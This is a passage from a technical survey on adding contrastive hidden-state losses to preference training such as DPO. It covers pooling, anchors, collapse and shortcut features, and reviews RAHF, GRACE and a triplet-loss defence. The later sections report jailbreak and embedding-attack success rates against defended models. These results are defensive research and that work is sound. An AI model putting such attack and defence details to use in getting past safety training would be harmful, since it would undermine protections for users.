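Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $\phi$ for those of the projection head $g$. The positive $p$ is usually $v(y_w)$, the vector of the chosen response, and the negative $n$ is $v(y_l)$, the vector of the rejected one. The anchor $a$ can come from several places, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ can be a triplet loss, InfoNCE or some other comparison of the three vectors.

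### Layer, pooling, head and distance

A loss at layer $\ell$ sends gradient only to the weights of that layer and the layers below it. Only the output-level loss trains the layers above. A loss in the middle of the network can therefore create a difference between the hidden states of good and bad answers at that layer, but DPO alone determines whether later layers use it. A loss at the last layer sends gradient to every layer and acts on the vectors just before the readout.

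The pooling method determines how the gradient is distributed over tokens. Under mean pooling, each of a response's $T$ hidden states receives $1/T$ of the gradient with respect to the mean, so a decisive word gets the same gradient as a comma. Under last-token pooling, the whole gradient enters at the last position and reaches earlier ones only through attention.

*CLIPO* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains models on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. It builds its representation in a typical way, averaging the last layer's hidden states over each answer, passing the average through a single linear layer as the head, and scaling the result to length 1. Freezing the head removed most of the benefit. On grade-school mathematics and general reasoning, the average score was 63.26 with a trained head, 62.48 with a frozen one and 62.13 without the contrastive term. On harder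 mathematics, the corresponding scores were 43.60, 42.63 and 42.25. This suggests that comparing hidden states directly is a poor way to measure similarity, but the differences are small, and the result may not carry over to a loss added to DPO because CLIPO's contrastive loss reaches the policy as a reward.

Scaling vectors to length 1 matters when the similarity is an inner product. Doubling the length of every vector multiplies all the inner products by four, which has the same effect on InfoNCE as dividing the temperature by four. Without a length constraint, scaling alone can make the softmax arbitrarily sharp, as Wang and Isola (2020) point out in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. A trained discriminator can replace a fixed distance formula, as in GANPO, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Latent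 Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*.

### Anchor, negatives and gradient

Using the prompt as the anchor takes the least extra compute, because the policy already computes the prompt's hidden states. The loss then makes the good answer more similar to the prompt than the bad answer is, and an answer can become more similar by repeating the prompt's wording. An anchor response sampled from the policy is closer to what the policy writes, but takes time to generate. Gradients cannot pass through the sampling step because tokens are discrete, so the loss would change how the policy represents the sampled answer, and only indirectly which answer it samples.

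A reference model's hidden state is a fixed target, which limits drift but also ties the policy to the reference model's errors. A class average, such as the mean vector of all chosen responses in a batch, is less sensitive to any single example, but it gives every good answer the same target regardless of the question.

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, combine reference states with a class average. They want to protect a model against prompts designed to extract harmful answers, so their two classes are harmful and benign text, not rejected and chosen responses. Let $h'$ be the trained model's hidden state on a harmful text, $h$ the frozen original model's state on the same text, and $\bar h'$ the average of the trained model's states over the harmful texts in the batch. With a distance $d$ for each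 comparison and a margin $m$, the loss on harmful text is

$$\max\big(0,\ d(h',\bar h') - d(h',h) + m\big)$$

The first triplet loss moves the trained model's state away from where the original model put it and toward the average, $\bar h'$. On benign text, a second triplet loss keeps the trained model's state near the original's and far from $\bar h'$. A penalty also limits changes to the output probabilities on benign text.

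The loss can use other negatives besides the rejected response. Responses to other prompts in the batch are already available, but an encoder can separate most of them by subject alone. Cui and colleagues instead sample 16 answers to each problem and use one correct answer as the positive for another. All the remaining answers, including correct ones, serve as negatives, so the loss also pushes correct answers apart. Averaging over all the correct answers as positives would avoid some of this, but it gave a gain of 0.56 points, compared with 1.13 for a single positive.

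Finally, the designer chooses which vectors receive gradient. If the positive and negative both come from a frozen reference model, only the anchor can move. If all three come from the policy, all three move, and they do so through shared weights. One training step with DPO, a prompt anchor and InfoNCE looks like this:

```
input: prompt x, chosen response y_w, rejected response y_l

# forward passes
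H_w, logp_w = policy(x, y_w)       # states at layer l, log-probability
H_l, logp_l = policy(x, y_l)
without gradient:
    ref_w = reference(x, y_w)      # log-probabilities only
    ref_l = reference(x, y_l)

# output-level loss
gap   = beta * ((logp_w - ref_w) - (logp_l - ref_l))
L_out = -log(sigmoid(gap))

# one vector each for anchor, positive and negative
a = unit(head(mean(H_w at prompt positions)))
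p = unit(head(mean(H_w at response positions)))
n = unit(head(mean(H_l at response positions)))

# representation loss
L_rep = -log(sigmoid((dot(a, p) - dot(a, n)) / tau))

# one update for policy and head together
L = average over the batch of (L_out + lambda * L_rep)
step(policy weights, head weights, gradient of L)
```

The function `unit` scales a vector to length 1. The loss adds little computation because DPO already runs the policy on both responses. A reference anchor would also need the reference model's hidden states, which DPO's forward passes through that model already produce.

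### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the anchor is $a = (1, 0)$, the chosen response's vector is $p = (0.8, 0.6)$ and the rejected response's vector is $n = (0.6, 0.8)$. All three have length 1. The squared distances are

$$\|a-p\|^2 = 0.2^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.4, \qquad \|a-n\|^2 = 0.4^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.8$$

The chosen response is already closer, but by less than a margin of 0.5, so the triplet loss is $0.4 - 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.1$. Differentiating it and reversing the sign gives the direction in which training moves each vector:

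| Vector | Position | Direction of update | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, $2(a-p)$ | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.4, −1.2) | Toward the anchor |
| Rejected, $2(n-a)$ | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 1.6) | Away from the anchor |
| Anchor, $2(p-n)$ | (1, 0) | (0.4, −0.4) | Away from both |

If all three vectors move by 0.01 times these amounts, the loss drops from 0.1 to about 0.048.

For InfoNCE, the cosines are 0.8 and 0.6, and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-0.2/\tau})$, which is about 0.51 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 0.13 at 0.1. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) derives the gradients. If $P$ is the softmax probability of the positive, training moves the chosen vector $p$ along $+a$ and the rejected vector $n$ along $-a$, both with strength $(1-P)/\tau$. After rescaling to length 1, the chosen vector has turned toward the anchor and the rejected one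 away from it, as with the triplet loss. The strength is 0.80 at a temperature of 0.5 and 1.19 at 0.1. Loss values at different temperatures are not comparable, because the lower temperature here gives a smaller loss but a larger push.

The last row of the table is the surprising one. The anchor moves away from the chosen response, because doing so takes it away from the rejected response even faster. If only the anchor can move, a step of 0.01 raises the squared distances to about 0.406 and 0.810, and the loss still falls. For unit vectors and a small step, the anchor's similarity to the chosen response decreases whenever

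$$\cos(p,n) > 1 - \cos(a,p)\,\big[\cos(a,p) - \cos(a,n)\big]$$

In the example, 0.96 is greater than 0.84. This condition should be common once the anchor is on the right side, because preference pairs often consist of similar answers. The effect resembles likelihood displacement, with distances in place of probabilities, and both occur because the loss depends only on a difference.

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo et al., 2023) addresses this problem in work mostly on simulated robots. The anchor is the policy itself, and the distance is between the actions it would take and those in a recorded sequence, so no hidden states are involved. A contrastive score based on the difference between $d_w$ and $d_l$, the distances to the preferred and dispreferred sequences, stays the same if both grow by the same amount. The paper therefore multiplies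 $d_l$ by a constant $c$ below 1, which makes the loss $-\log\sigma(c\,d_l - d_w)$. With $c = 0.5$, moving from distances of 1 and 2 to distances of 3 and 4 raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.31, whereas with $c = 1$ it would not change. The same correction could work for hidden states. Logging both distances, not just their difference, would show whether a run needs it.

### Embeddings that the policy cannot change

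Some objectives take their vectors from a separate text encoder whose weights stay fixed. If the encoder $e$ reads fixed responses from the dataset, none of its outputs depends on $\theta$, and

$$\nabla_\theta\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}\big(e(x), e(y_w), e(y_l)\big)\Big] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}}(\theta)$$

*DPO Kernels* (Das, Trivedy and colleagues, 2025) uses the off-the-shelf encoder jina-embeddings-v3 to add an embedding term to its hybrid loss. This term shifts the reported loss by a constant for each pair and has no effect on training.

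A frozen encoder can still affect training if its score enters the formula differently. Putting the score inside the logistic function, as in $-\log\sigma(\Delta\hat r + \gamma\,\Delta e)$, changes the size of each update. Here $\Delta\hat r$ is the gap between the implicit rewards, and $\Delta e$ is the gap between the encoder's similarity scores. At the start of training $\Delta\hat r$ is zero, so the update has a weight of 0.5 without the encoder term and 0.12 if $\gamma\,\Delta e$ is 2. The policy therefore learns less from pairs that the encoder already separates. This reweights the data, but DPO still determines the direction of each pair's update. The encoder's score can also act as a reward for responses that the policy samples, because the policy then influences which texts the encoder scores.

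There are two ways to test whether the extra term affects training. The gradient of the term with respect to the policy's weights should not be zero. Alternatively, two runs with the same random seed, one with the term and one without, should end with different weights.

### Separation that does not reach the output

A loss on the policy's own hidden states has a gradient, but the resulting change may not affect any token the policy outputs. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, and the later computation scores the good next token above the bad one by the first coordinate alone. Moving the state from $(2, 0)$ to $(2, 3)$ leaves the gap between the tokens at 2, but the cosine between the old and new states is only 0.55, which a contrastive loss could count as a large gain in separation. Real transformers differ from this simplified example because they normalise the vector before the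 readout, so growth in one coordinate shrinks the others and changes the scores a little. The vocabulary also usually has far more tokens than the state has dimensions, so few directions at the last layer have no effect at all, but the same failure can still occur along a direction that has little effect.

An intervention can show whether the rest of the network uses the separation that the loss creates between chosen and rejected hidden states. Zhang and colleagues switched off single components of a model and found cases in which one such change reversed the preference in the generated answer. A researcher could apply the same test to a direction by subtracting from every hidden state its component along the difference between the average chosen and the average rejected vector, then recomputing the probabilities. If the policy's preferences hardly change, the rest of the network does not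 use the separation.

A related difficulty is that the hidden states of two answers differ only after the policy has selected the first word that distinguishes them. For example, "The sky is blue because air scatters blue light" and "The sky is blue because it reflects the ocean" have the same text and the same hidden states up to and including "because". The policy then selects "air" or "it", and the hidden states differ only from that word onward.

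The InfoNCE gradients make this more precise. Under mean pooling, the state at "because" is part of both averages. It receives a push along $+a$ from the chosen response and one along $-a$ from the rejected response, divided by the lengths $T_w$ and $T_l$. Without a head or rescaling, the direct push on this state is

$$\frac{1-P}{\tau}\Big(\frac{1}{T_w} - \frac{1}{T_l}\Big)\,a$$

The loss has exactly zero direct effect on the hidden state at the fork, where the two answers diverge, if the answers are of equal length. It can still change that state indirectly, because later positions attend to it and all positions share weights. DPO acts directly at the fork by raising the score of the preferred answer's next token and lowering the score of the rejected answer's.

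A representation loss may teach a policy to recognise a bad answer once it is complete without making the policy less likely to write one. The clearest case is last-token pooling at the end marker, because the hidden state there is not used to predict any of the response's tokens. This is a deduction from the architecture, and the size of the effect in practice is an open question. Zhang and colleagues draw a related distinction between behaviour a model can produce in some of many attempts and behaviour it produces reliably.

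Simko and colleagues report a case in which a model got better at recognising true answers but worse at writing them. They used TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, to evaluate RepBend, an earlier safety defence that also trains on hidden states, though not on preference pairs. When Llama 3 8B had to pick the single true answer from a list, RepBend raised its score from 36.2 to 41.0. When the model had to write an answer, its score fell from 46.4 to 2.1, which Simko and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Anyone who looked only at the multiple-choice scores would have concluded that the model had improved.

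The corresponding check in preference training tracks three quantities on held-out prompts: how often the hidden states rank a pair correctly, how often the output probabilities do, and how often judges prefer the policy's answers. A rise in only the first would indicate that the model has learned to recognize better answers but not to generate them.

### Length, style and topic as shortcuts

A contrastive loss rewards any feature that separates positives from negatives. If chosen responses in a dataset tend to be longer, more polite or full of bullet points, the policy can lower the loss by encoding those traits more strongly, even if it encodes response quality no better.

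Robinson and colleagues proved that reaching the lowest possible InfoNCE loss doesn't show which features an encoder has kept. They consider inputs with several independent, uniformly distributed features and let the number of negatives grow without limit. For any one feature, some encoder that keeps it and another that discards it both reach the minimum. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) adds that training can also get stuck at solutions that discard features but have a loss very close to the minimum.

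Robinson and colleagues trained 33 image encoders on pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture, with ten possible values for each. Encoders with a lower loss recognised colour better but shape and texture worse. Colour was the easy feature, which even an untrained network represented well. Lower temperatures, which give more weight to negatives that resemble the anchor, improved recognition of shape and texture but worsened recognition of colour.

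For a policy, surface traits such as length probably play the role of colour. The results for *CLIPO* fit the idea that hard comparisons help, although they do not test it directly. Lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.02 raised the average on harder mathematics from 42.13 to 43.60, but at 0.015 the average fell to 42.91. But the average over the three competition benchmarks fell by two points between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.05, so part of the difference is probably noise.

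The choice of negatives determines which shortcuts are available. Another theorem by Robinson and colleagues shows that if the anchor, positive and negatives all share certain features, any encoder that minimises the loss discards those features. When the rejected response is the only negative, topic is such a shared feature, so the loss does not reward the policy for representing it. If the negatives are responses to other prompts, topic separates nearly every example and becomes the easiest shortcut. Mixing the two sources may help, but harder comparisons alone did not solve the problem in the image experiments, where improving the representation of one feature usually worsened that of another.

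Each shortcut needs its own test. For length, the hidden states should still rank pairs correctly when the chosen response is the shorter one. For style, one can rewrite both responses in the same style and measure the separation again. For topic, one can examine the nearest neighbours of a response's vector. If they all concern the same subject, whether or not they are good answers, the representation has learned the subject.

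### When repulsion removes shared content

Two answers to the same prompt usually have most things in common. Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue, and one answer says that it reflects the ocean. That answer is wrong about the cause, but it is in English, addresses the question and correctly takes the sky to be blue. A loss that pushes the answer's whole vector away from the anchor also pushes away these shared features.

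DPO has a version of this problem. Lv and colleagues argue that because the two responses share many tokens, the push to lower the rejected response's probability can outweigh the shrinking push to raise the chosen one's, so that both probabilities fall. *GAW-PO* (2026) attributes the problem to DPO penalising every token of a rejected response equally, whether or not that token made the response worse. It reduces the penalty on tokens where the penalty appears to interfere with preferred behaviour.

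A representation loss with mean pooling also weights all tokens equally. In the two answers about the sky, the direct pushes on the shared opening largely cancel, as they do at the fork. After the texts diverge, the pushes no longer cancel. If both answers later mention sunlight, that word has a different hidden state in each, and the loss moves one toward the anchor and the other away. Pooling could use token weights like those in *GAW-PO*, but that would be a new method and would need its own tests.

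How far the repulsion can go depends on the distance. A triplet loss stops once the margin is met, and cosine similarity cannot fall below −1. RepBend uses Euclidean distances without such a limit, and Simko and colleagues note that its distance terms can diverge to negative infinity, so training needs careful stopping rules. They compared the defences on Llama 3 8B Instruct using GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems that has nothing to do with harmful requests:

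| Model | Repulsion | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 75.4 |
| Circuit breakers | Stops when vectors are perpendicular | 75.4 |
| RepBend | No limit | 49.1 |
| Triplet defence | Stops at a margin | 74.3 |

Circuit breakers, another safety defence, turn the hidden states on harmful text away from the original model's. The pattern is consistent with unlimited repulsion damaging unrelated abilities, but the comparison doesn't isolate that factor, because the researchers used released versions of circuit breakers and RepBend, which other teams had trained with different losses and settings. These methods also separate harmful text from benign text, which have much less in common than two answers to one question. Repulsion between preference pairs would therefore have more shared content to damage.

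The natural check is to test the model on benchmarks outside the preference data, especially those that require it to write. Comparing the policy's log-probability on ordinary text with the reference model's at regular intervals takes less compute. If the policy's log-probability falls steadily while the representation loss improves, that would be a reason to lower $\lambda$ or the margin.

### Collapse

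The opposite failure is that vectors become too similar. Wang and Isola describe what prevents it in terms of two properties. Alignment means that positive pairs lie close together, and uniformity means that the vectors as a whole spread evenly over the sphere of unit vectors. They measure them with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{positive pairs}}\,\|u-v\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{random pairs}}\; e^{-2\|u-v\|^2}$$

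Lower values are better for both the alignment and uniformity measures. As the number of random negatives grows, InfoNCE minus a constant provably approaches the sum of two terms. The first is smallest when alignment is perfect, and the second is smallest when uniformity is perfect, provided that the encoder can achieve perfect uniformity.

Complete collapse gives perfect alignment, and Wang and Isola observed collapse in image encoders when they weighted alignment much more heavily than uniformity. The encoders remained good, and fairly insensitive to the exact weights, as long as the ratio of the alignment weight to the uniformity weight was below about four. Fine-tuning an existing encoder on only one of the two losses improved that measure but worsened the other measure and the encoder's accuracy.

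The theorem assumes many negatives drawn at random from the data. A preference pair supplies only one, a rejected response to the same prompt. This is enough to rule out complete collapse as a minimum, since with identical vectors the triplet loss equals its margin and two-way InfoNCE equals $\log 2$. But it still allows a partial collapse, in which every chosen response maps to one vector and every rejected response to the opposite vector. If the anchor is the average chosen vector, the squared distances are then 0 and 4, and the triplet loss is zero for any margin up to 4. The representation would hold one bit per response, so a chosen answer about the sky would have the same vector as a chosen recipe. The formula permits this state, but how closely a trained policy would approach it depends on $\lambda$, the head and the output-level loss, since predicting tokens still requires detailed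 hidden states.

The uniformity measure can distinguish these cases. It is 0 when all vectors coincide and about −0.69 for two equally large, opposite clusters. For vectors spread evenly over a sphere of high dimension, it approaches −4. Wang and Isola's code for both measures is fewer than ten lines long, so logging them during training takes little work.

In their experiments on text, the measures worked better as diagnostics than as a training loss. Sentence encoders that scored well on both tended to classify movie and product reviews accurately. But training on the two measures alone gave 73.8% accuracy on movie reviews, compared with 77.5% for the contrastive loss. A policy's raw hidden states also start far from uniform, since they tend to have positive inner products with one another, so the right baseline is the value before preference training. Computing the measures both before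 and after the head helps detect collapse, because a head that amplifies small differences can produce well-spread outputs even when the hidden states have collapsed.

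## Separating chosen from rejected inside the policy's layers

The most direct way to build a representation loss is to move the policy's own hidden states using responses that annotators have already labelled. Some methods of this kind contrast good responses with bad ones, while the earliest contrasts two sets of hidden states for the same response.

### RAHF: one response, two sets of hidden states

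Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering*, introduced representation alignment from human feedback (RAHF). Its first step teaches a model the difference between preferred and dispreferred behaviour. In the single-model version, each prompt comes with an instruction to act either as a good, honest assistant or as a bad, dishonest one. Let $c$ be the instruction that matches a response $y$ (good for a chosen response, bad for a rejected one) and $c^*$ the opposite instruction. The contrastive part of the loss is

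$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y \mid c, x) - \log\pi(y \mid c^*, x)\big)$$

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, but it compares two instructions for one response instead of two responses to one prompt. The two-model version, which is simpler, fine-tunes one copy of the model on chosen responses and another on rejected ones.

The second step runs the same response through the network twice, once in each mode, and subtracts the hidden states token by token:

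$$v_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell)}(\text{good}) - h_t^{(\ell)}(\text{bad})$$

Because the response is identical in both runs, the two sets of hidden states line up and RAHF needs no pooling. The third step trains a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of the frozen original model, to reproduce the original hidden states shifted along this difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RAHF}} = \Big\|\,h_t^{(\ell)}(\theta) - \big(h_t^{(\ell)}(\text{original}) + \kappa\, v_t^{(\ell)}\big)\Big\|^2$$

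The main experiments used a strength $\kappa$ of 5 and every second layer from 10 to 20 in a 32-layer model. Suppose the original state is (1, 0), the good one (1.1, 0.2) and the bad one (0.9, 0.1). The good state minus the bad one is (0.2, 0.1), and adding 5 times this difference to the original state gives a target of (2, 0.5). The target is far beyond the good state, so RAHF extrapolates from the contrast rather than just imitating the better mode.

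This design avoids two of the problems with contrasting a chosen and a rejected response. The two runs contain the same words, so the length and topic of the response cannot explain the difference between them. The hidden states also differ before the point where a good and a bad answer would diverge. In "The sky is blue because", the state at "because" depends on which mode the model is in, so the loss acts directly on the state used to predict the next word.

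The last step minimizes only the squared error, with no DPO term. All the information about preferences comes from the first step, which trains on output probabilities. When Liu and colleagues skipped that step and took differences from a model that had not learned the preferences, the resulting model scored 4.41 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten. With the first step, the single-model version scored 5.51 and the two-model version scored 5.74.

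### RAHF against DPO

Liu and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on UltraFeedback. In the table below, the AlpacaEval column shows the share of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's. The last column shows the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chosen responses | 73.5% | 4.77 | 55.9 |
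| DPO | 83.7% | 5.68 | 56.5 |
| RAHF, two models | 87.0% | 5.74 | 56.6 |
| RAHF, one model | 87.4% | 5.51 | 57.3 |

RAHF's advantage over DPO on AlpacaEval is 3 to 4 points, or roughly two standard errors with 805 prompts. On MT-Bench, the single-model version did worse than DPO. Human judges preferred the single-model version in 41% of comparisons and DPO in 21%, and the rest were ties. With Mistral-7B as the starting point, the two-model version scored 94.2% on AlpacaEval, compared with 91.6% for DPO, and 6.06 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.18.

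The setup favoured RAHF partly because RAHF trained on more data. DPO used one part of UltraFeedback, while RAHF used the same part for its first step and a further part for its last. RAHF's advantage also depends heavily on its settings, which Liu and colleagues took from earlier work on steering hidden states. With a strength of 1 or 10 instead of 5, both versions scored between 67% and 74% on AlpacaEval, well below DPO. Moving the single-model version to layers 2 to 12 cut its score to 62.4%, and moving it to layers 20 to 30 cut it to 76.3%. The two-model version scored only 26.9% at layers 20 to 30. Liu and colleagues suggest that differences between hidden states grow with depth, so the same strength disturbs late layers more.

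RAHF is good evidence that training hidden states toward a target can teach a policy general preferences about as well as DPO does. It doesn't show whether the two work better together, since no experiment trained one model on both losses.

### GRACE: a preference loss with terms for distance

GRACE (Geometric Representation-Aware Contrastive Enhancement) combines the two kinds of loss. In *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment*, Khanna, Kumar and colleagues (2025) designed it to protect models against jailbreaks, prompts written to get past safety training. They argue that DPO teaches a model to refuse without separating harmful responses from safe ones internally, so a jailbreak can succeed by producing hidden states close to those of a safe exchange.

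GRACE represents each response by a weighted average over layers as well as tokens. With $h^{(\ell)}(y)$ for the average hidden state of response $y$ at layer $\ell$,

$$z(y) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell\, h^{(\ell)}(y), \qquad w_\ell = \frac{e^{a_\ell}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}$$

Each layer has a trainable score $a_\ell$, so training can give more weight to the layers that matter. In a 30-layer model, the learned weights peaked between layers 12 and 20, roughly the range that worked best for RAHF.

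The loss has three parts. Let $y_s$ be a safe response and $y_a$ an adversarial one, and let $z_s$, $z_u$ and $z_j$ be the vectors of a safe, an openly unsafe and a jailbreak response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_a \mid x)} - \rho\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_a \mid x)}\right)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = \max(0,\ M - \|z_s - z_u\|) + \max(0,\ M - \|z_s - z_j\|)$$

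$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{merge}} = \max(0,\ \|z_u - z_j\| - \delta)$$

The first is a relaxed version of DPO. Setting $\rho$ to 1 gives the DPO loss with $\beta = 1$, and setting it to 0 removes the reference model. The relaxation matters when the reference model gives the harmful answer a higher probability than the safe one. Suppose the harmful answer's log-probability is 4 higher. A policy that gives both answers equal probability then has a DPO loss of only 0.02, so training barely moves it further towards the safe answer. With $\rho = 0.5$, the value that Khanna and colleagues found best, the loss is 0.13, and with $\rho = 0$ it is 0.69.

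The second part pushes safe responses at least a distance $M$ from both kinds of harmful response. The third pulls the two harmful kinds to within $\delta$ of each other, on the reasoning that they share a fault despite their different styles. The experiments used $M = 2$ and $\delta = 1$ and weighted all losses equally.

The distance terms compare responses to different prompts. The safe examples are factual questions with correct answers from MMLU, a set of exam questions. The unsafe examples come from RealToxicityPrompts, and the jailbreaks come from ALKALI, a 9,000-prompt benchmark introduced in the same paper. Differences in subject could therefore satisfy much of the separation term. Khanna and colleagues trained their ordinary DPO baseline on closer pairs, in which the chosen response was a refusal and the rejected one was a harmful answer to the same prompt.

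### What GRACE leaves frozen

Khanna and colleagues keep the base model frozen during all of this, which has a consequence they do not discuss. If the model's weights are fixed, so is every hidden state $h^{(\ell)}(y)$. The separation and merging terms can change only the layer weights, and a weighted average cannot separate two responses by more than the best single layer does:

$$\|z_s - z_u\| = \Big\|\sum_\ell w_\ell\big(h^{(\ell)}(y_s) - h^{(\ell)}(y_u)\big)\Big\| \le \max_\ell \big\|h^{(\ell)}(y_s) - h^{(\ell)}(y_u)\big\|$$

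GRACE therefore selects layers where the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses are already separated. It does not change the policy's hidden states, although its stated aim is to reshape the model's internal geometry.

GRACE gives conflicting accounts of how the model's output changes. One passage describes a trainable "alignment head" that replaces or supplements the output layer, while others say that the method needs no additional heads and leaves text generation untouched. Only the first description could explain a change in behaviour, because a frozen model with an unchanged output layer would give every response the same probability as before. If that description is right, the distance terms affect the output only by changing the mixture of layers that the head receives.

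The listed training settings are also hard to reconcile with the strongly peaked profile. The optimiser, a version of Adam, changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate, here 0.00003, at every step. If the training set was about the size of ALKALI, three passes in batches of 32 would take around 840 steps and move each layer score by about 0.03. The weights would stay almost uniform, so the peaked profile must have needed far more steps or a higher learning rate.

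### How much of GRACE's gain comes from the distance terms

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw a response in breach of the safety rules:

| Method and model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, Llama-3 8B | 67.4% | 63.8% |
| DPO, DeepSeek 7B | 65.1% | 61.7% |
| GRACE, Vicuna-1.5 | 64.8% | 38.7% |

Khanna and colleagues give GRACE's reduction as up to 39% in some places and up to 30% in others, and once call it absolute. For Vicuna, the rate falls by 26 points, or 40% of its starting value, so the higher figures make most sense as relative reductions. DPO's relative reduction is about 5%, which fits the paper's statement that GRACE does six to eight times better.

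The difference is large, but GRACE changes several things at once. It trains different parts of the model, relaxes the reference model's influence, adds data from MMLU and RealToxicityPrompts, and adds the two distance terms. Training also stopped when the attack success rate levelled off. If that rate was measured on the test prompts, the reported result would be somewhat too favourable.

The ablations vary the loss terms but measure only how well the pooled vectors cluster. The separation score below is the distance between the centres of the safe and adversarial groups, divided by the sum of their spreads. The vulnerability index combines such measures on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

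| Loss | Separation score | Vulnerability index |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 1.01 | Not given |
| Preference and separation | 2.27 | 48.2 |
| All three terms | 3.81 | 24.3 |

Both measures use the same pooled vectors that the distance terms train. A loss that rewards distance between groups should increase the distance between groups, so the table confirms that the optimisation worked. The test of layer weights has the same limitation. Learned weights gave a separation score of 3.81, a plain average of layers 12 to 20 gave 2.71, and the final layer alone gave 1.12. (The paper's comparison with DPO appears to print the reciprocal of this score, so there a lower number means better separation.)

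The distance terms could therefore account for anywhere from none to most of the safety gain. To find out, one could train the same head on the same preference data with both distance terms switched off, then measure attack success. Khanna and colleagues also state that performance on ordinary prompts did not fall, but they give no scores.

### A triplet loss with no ranking loss

The triplet defence that Simko and colleagues presented at EMNLP in November 2025 comes closer to isolating the effect of a loss on hidden states. It uses 10,000 benign and 10,000 harmful examples, with no DPO term or preference pairs. Unlike GRACE, it changes the model through low-rank adapters, so it moves the hidden states. It applies the loss to layers 20 to 31.

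The aim also differs from that of preference training. Simko and colleagues want a model that breaks down when given a harmful prompt and behaves normally otherwise. The loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead of a harmful answer.

They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct against two attacks that change the text of a prompt and one that works on the model's input embeddings. The triplet defence reduced the success rate of both text attacks to zero, from between 19% and 53% depending on the attack and the classifier that judged the responses. The embedding attack was harder to stop. The table gives the share of 41 harmful requests on which at least one of six attempts succeeded, according to each of two classifiers:

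| Model | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 29.3% | 90.2% |
| RepBend | 39.0% | 73.2% |
| Triplet defence | 12.2% | 65.9% |
| Triplet defence with hard examples | 4.9% | 75.6% |

The method in the last row adds harmful examples trained to be hard to distinguish from benign ones. It does best under one classifier and worse than the plain version under the other. Simko and colleagues explain that HarmBench tends to score a response by its opening tokens, even when the rest is incoherent. Many of these responses apparently begin by complying and then become incoherent. A loss on the hidden states of harmful text could plausibly cause this, because it disrupts the text once it has started and has a less direct effect on whether the model starts it.

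General ability survived well. Beyond the one-point loss on GSM8K, the plain triplet defence changed the scores as follows:

| Benchmark | Original | Triplet defence |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 63.7 | 63.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 81.6 | 81.3 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 57.8 | 59.6 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 46.4 | 45.7 |

The penalty on changes in output probabilities for benign text may have helped preserve general ability. However, circuit breakers have no such penalty and preserved it equally well, so keeping the hidden states of benign text near their original values may be enough. Mistral 7B also kept its general ability, but attacks succeeded far more often than on Llama, and the defence was only slightly better than circuit breakers.

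The ablations separate the jobs that the loss does on hidden states. Under the embedding attack, with StrongREJECT as the judge, the number of successful requests out of 41 was:

| What the loss does | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Keeps benign states in place, moves harmful states from their old positions | 9 |
| Also pulls harmful states together | 3 |
| Also pushes benign states away from harmful ones | 5 |

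The last addition most resembles a contrast between chosen and rejected responses, but it brought no gain here. It did do slightly better against one of the text attacks, and it made the change in hidden states more uniform across translated and oddly capitalised versions of the same request. The numbers are small, but pulling harmful states together appears to have helped, while the benefit of explicit separation is uncertain.

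### A contrast that improves an output-level loss

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, offers a cleaner test of whether a hidden-state contrast adds anything. One popular method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), keeps only the rejected side of the DPO loss and lowers the probability of the text to be forgotten. SimNPO does the same without a reference model. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) added a contrastive loss on the model's hidden states to NPO, SimNPO and three other methods.

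Their anchor $a$ is the mean-pooled hidden state of a text to be forgotten. The positive $p$ comes from a paraphrase of it, and the negatives $n_k$ come from texts that the model should keep. Each anchor faces 32 negatives, and the loss averages over them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = -\frac{2\tau}{32}\sum_{k=1}^{32}\log\sigma\left(\frac{\cos(a,p) - \cos(a,n_k)}{\tau}\right)$$

Dropout randomly sets some coordinates to zero, which makes the anchor and positive differ further. The full objective adds this weighted term to the unlearning loss and an ordinary loss that preserves the other texts.

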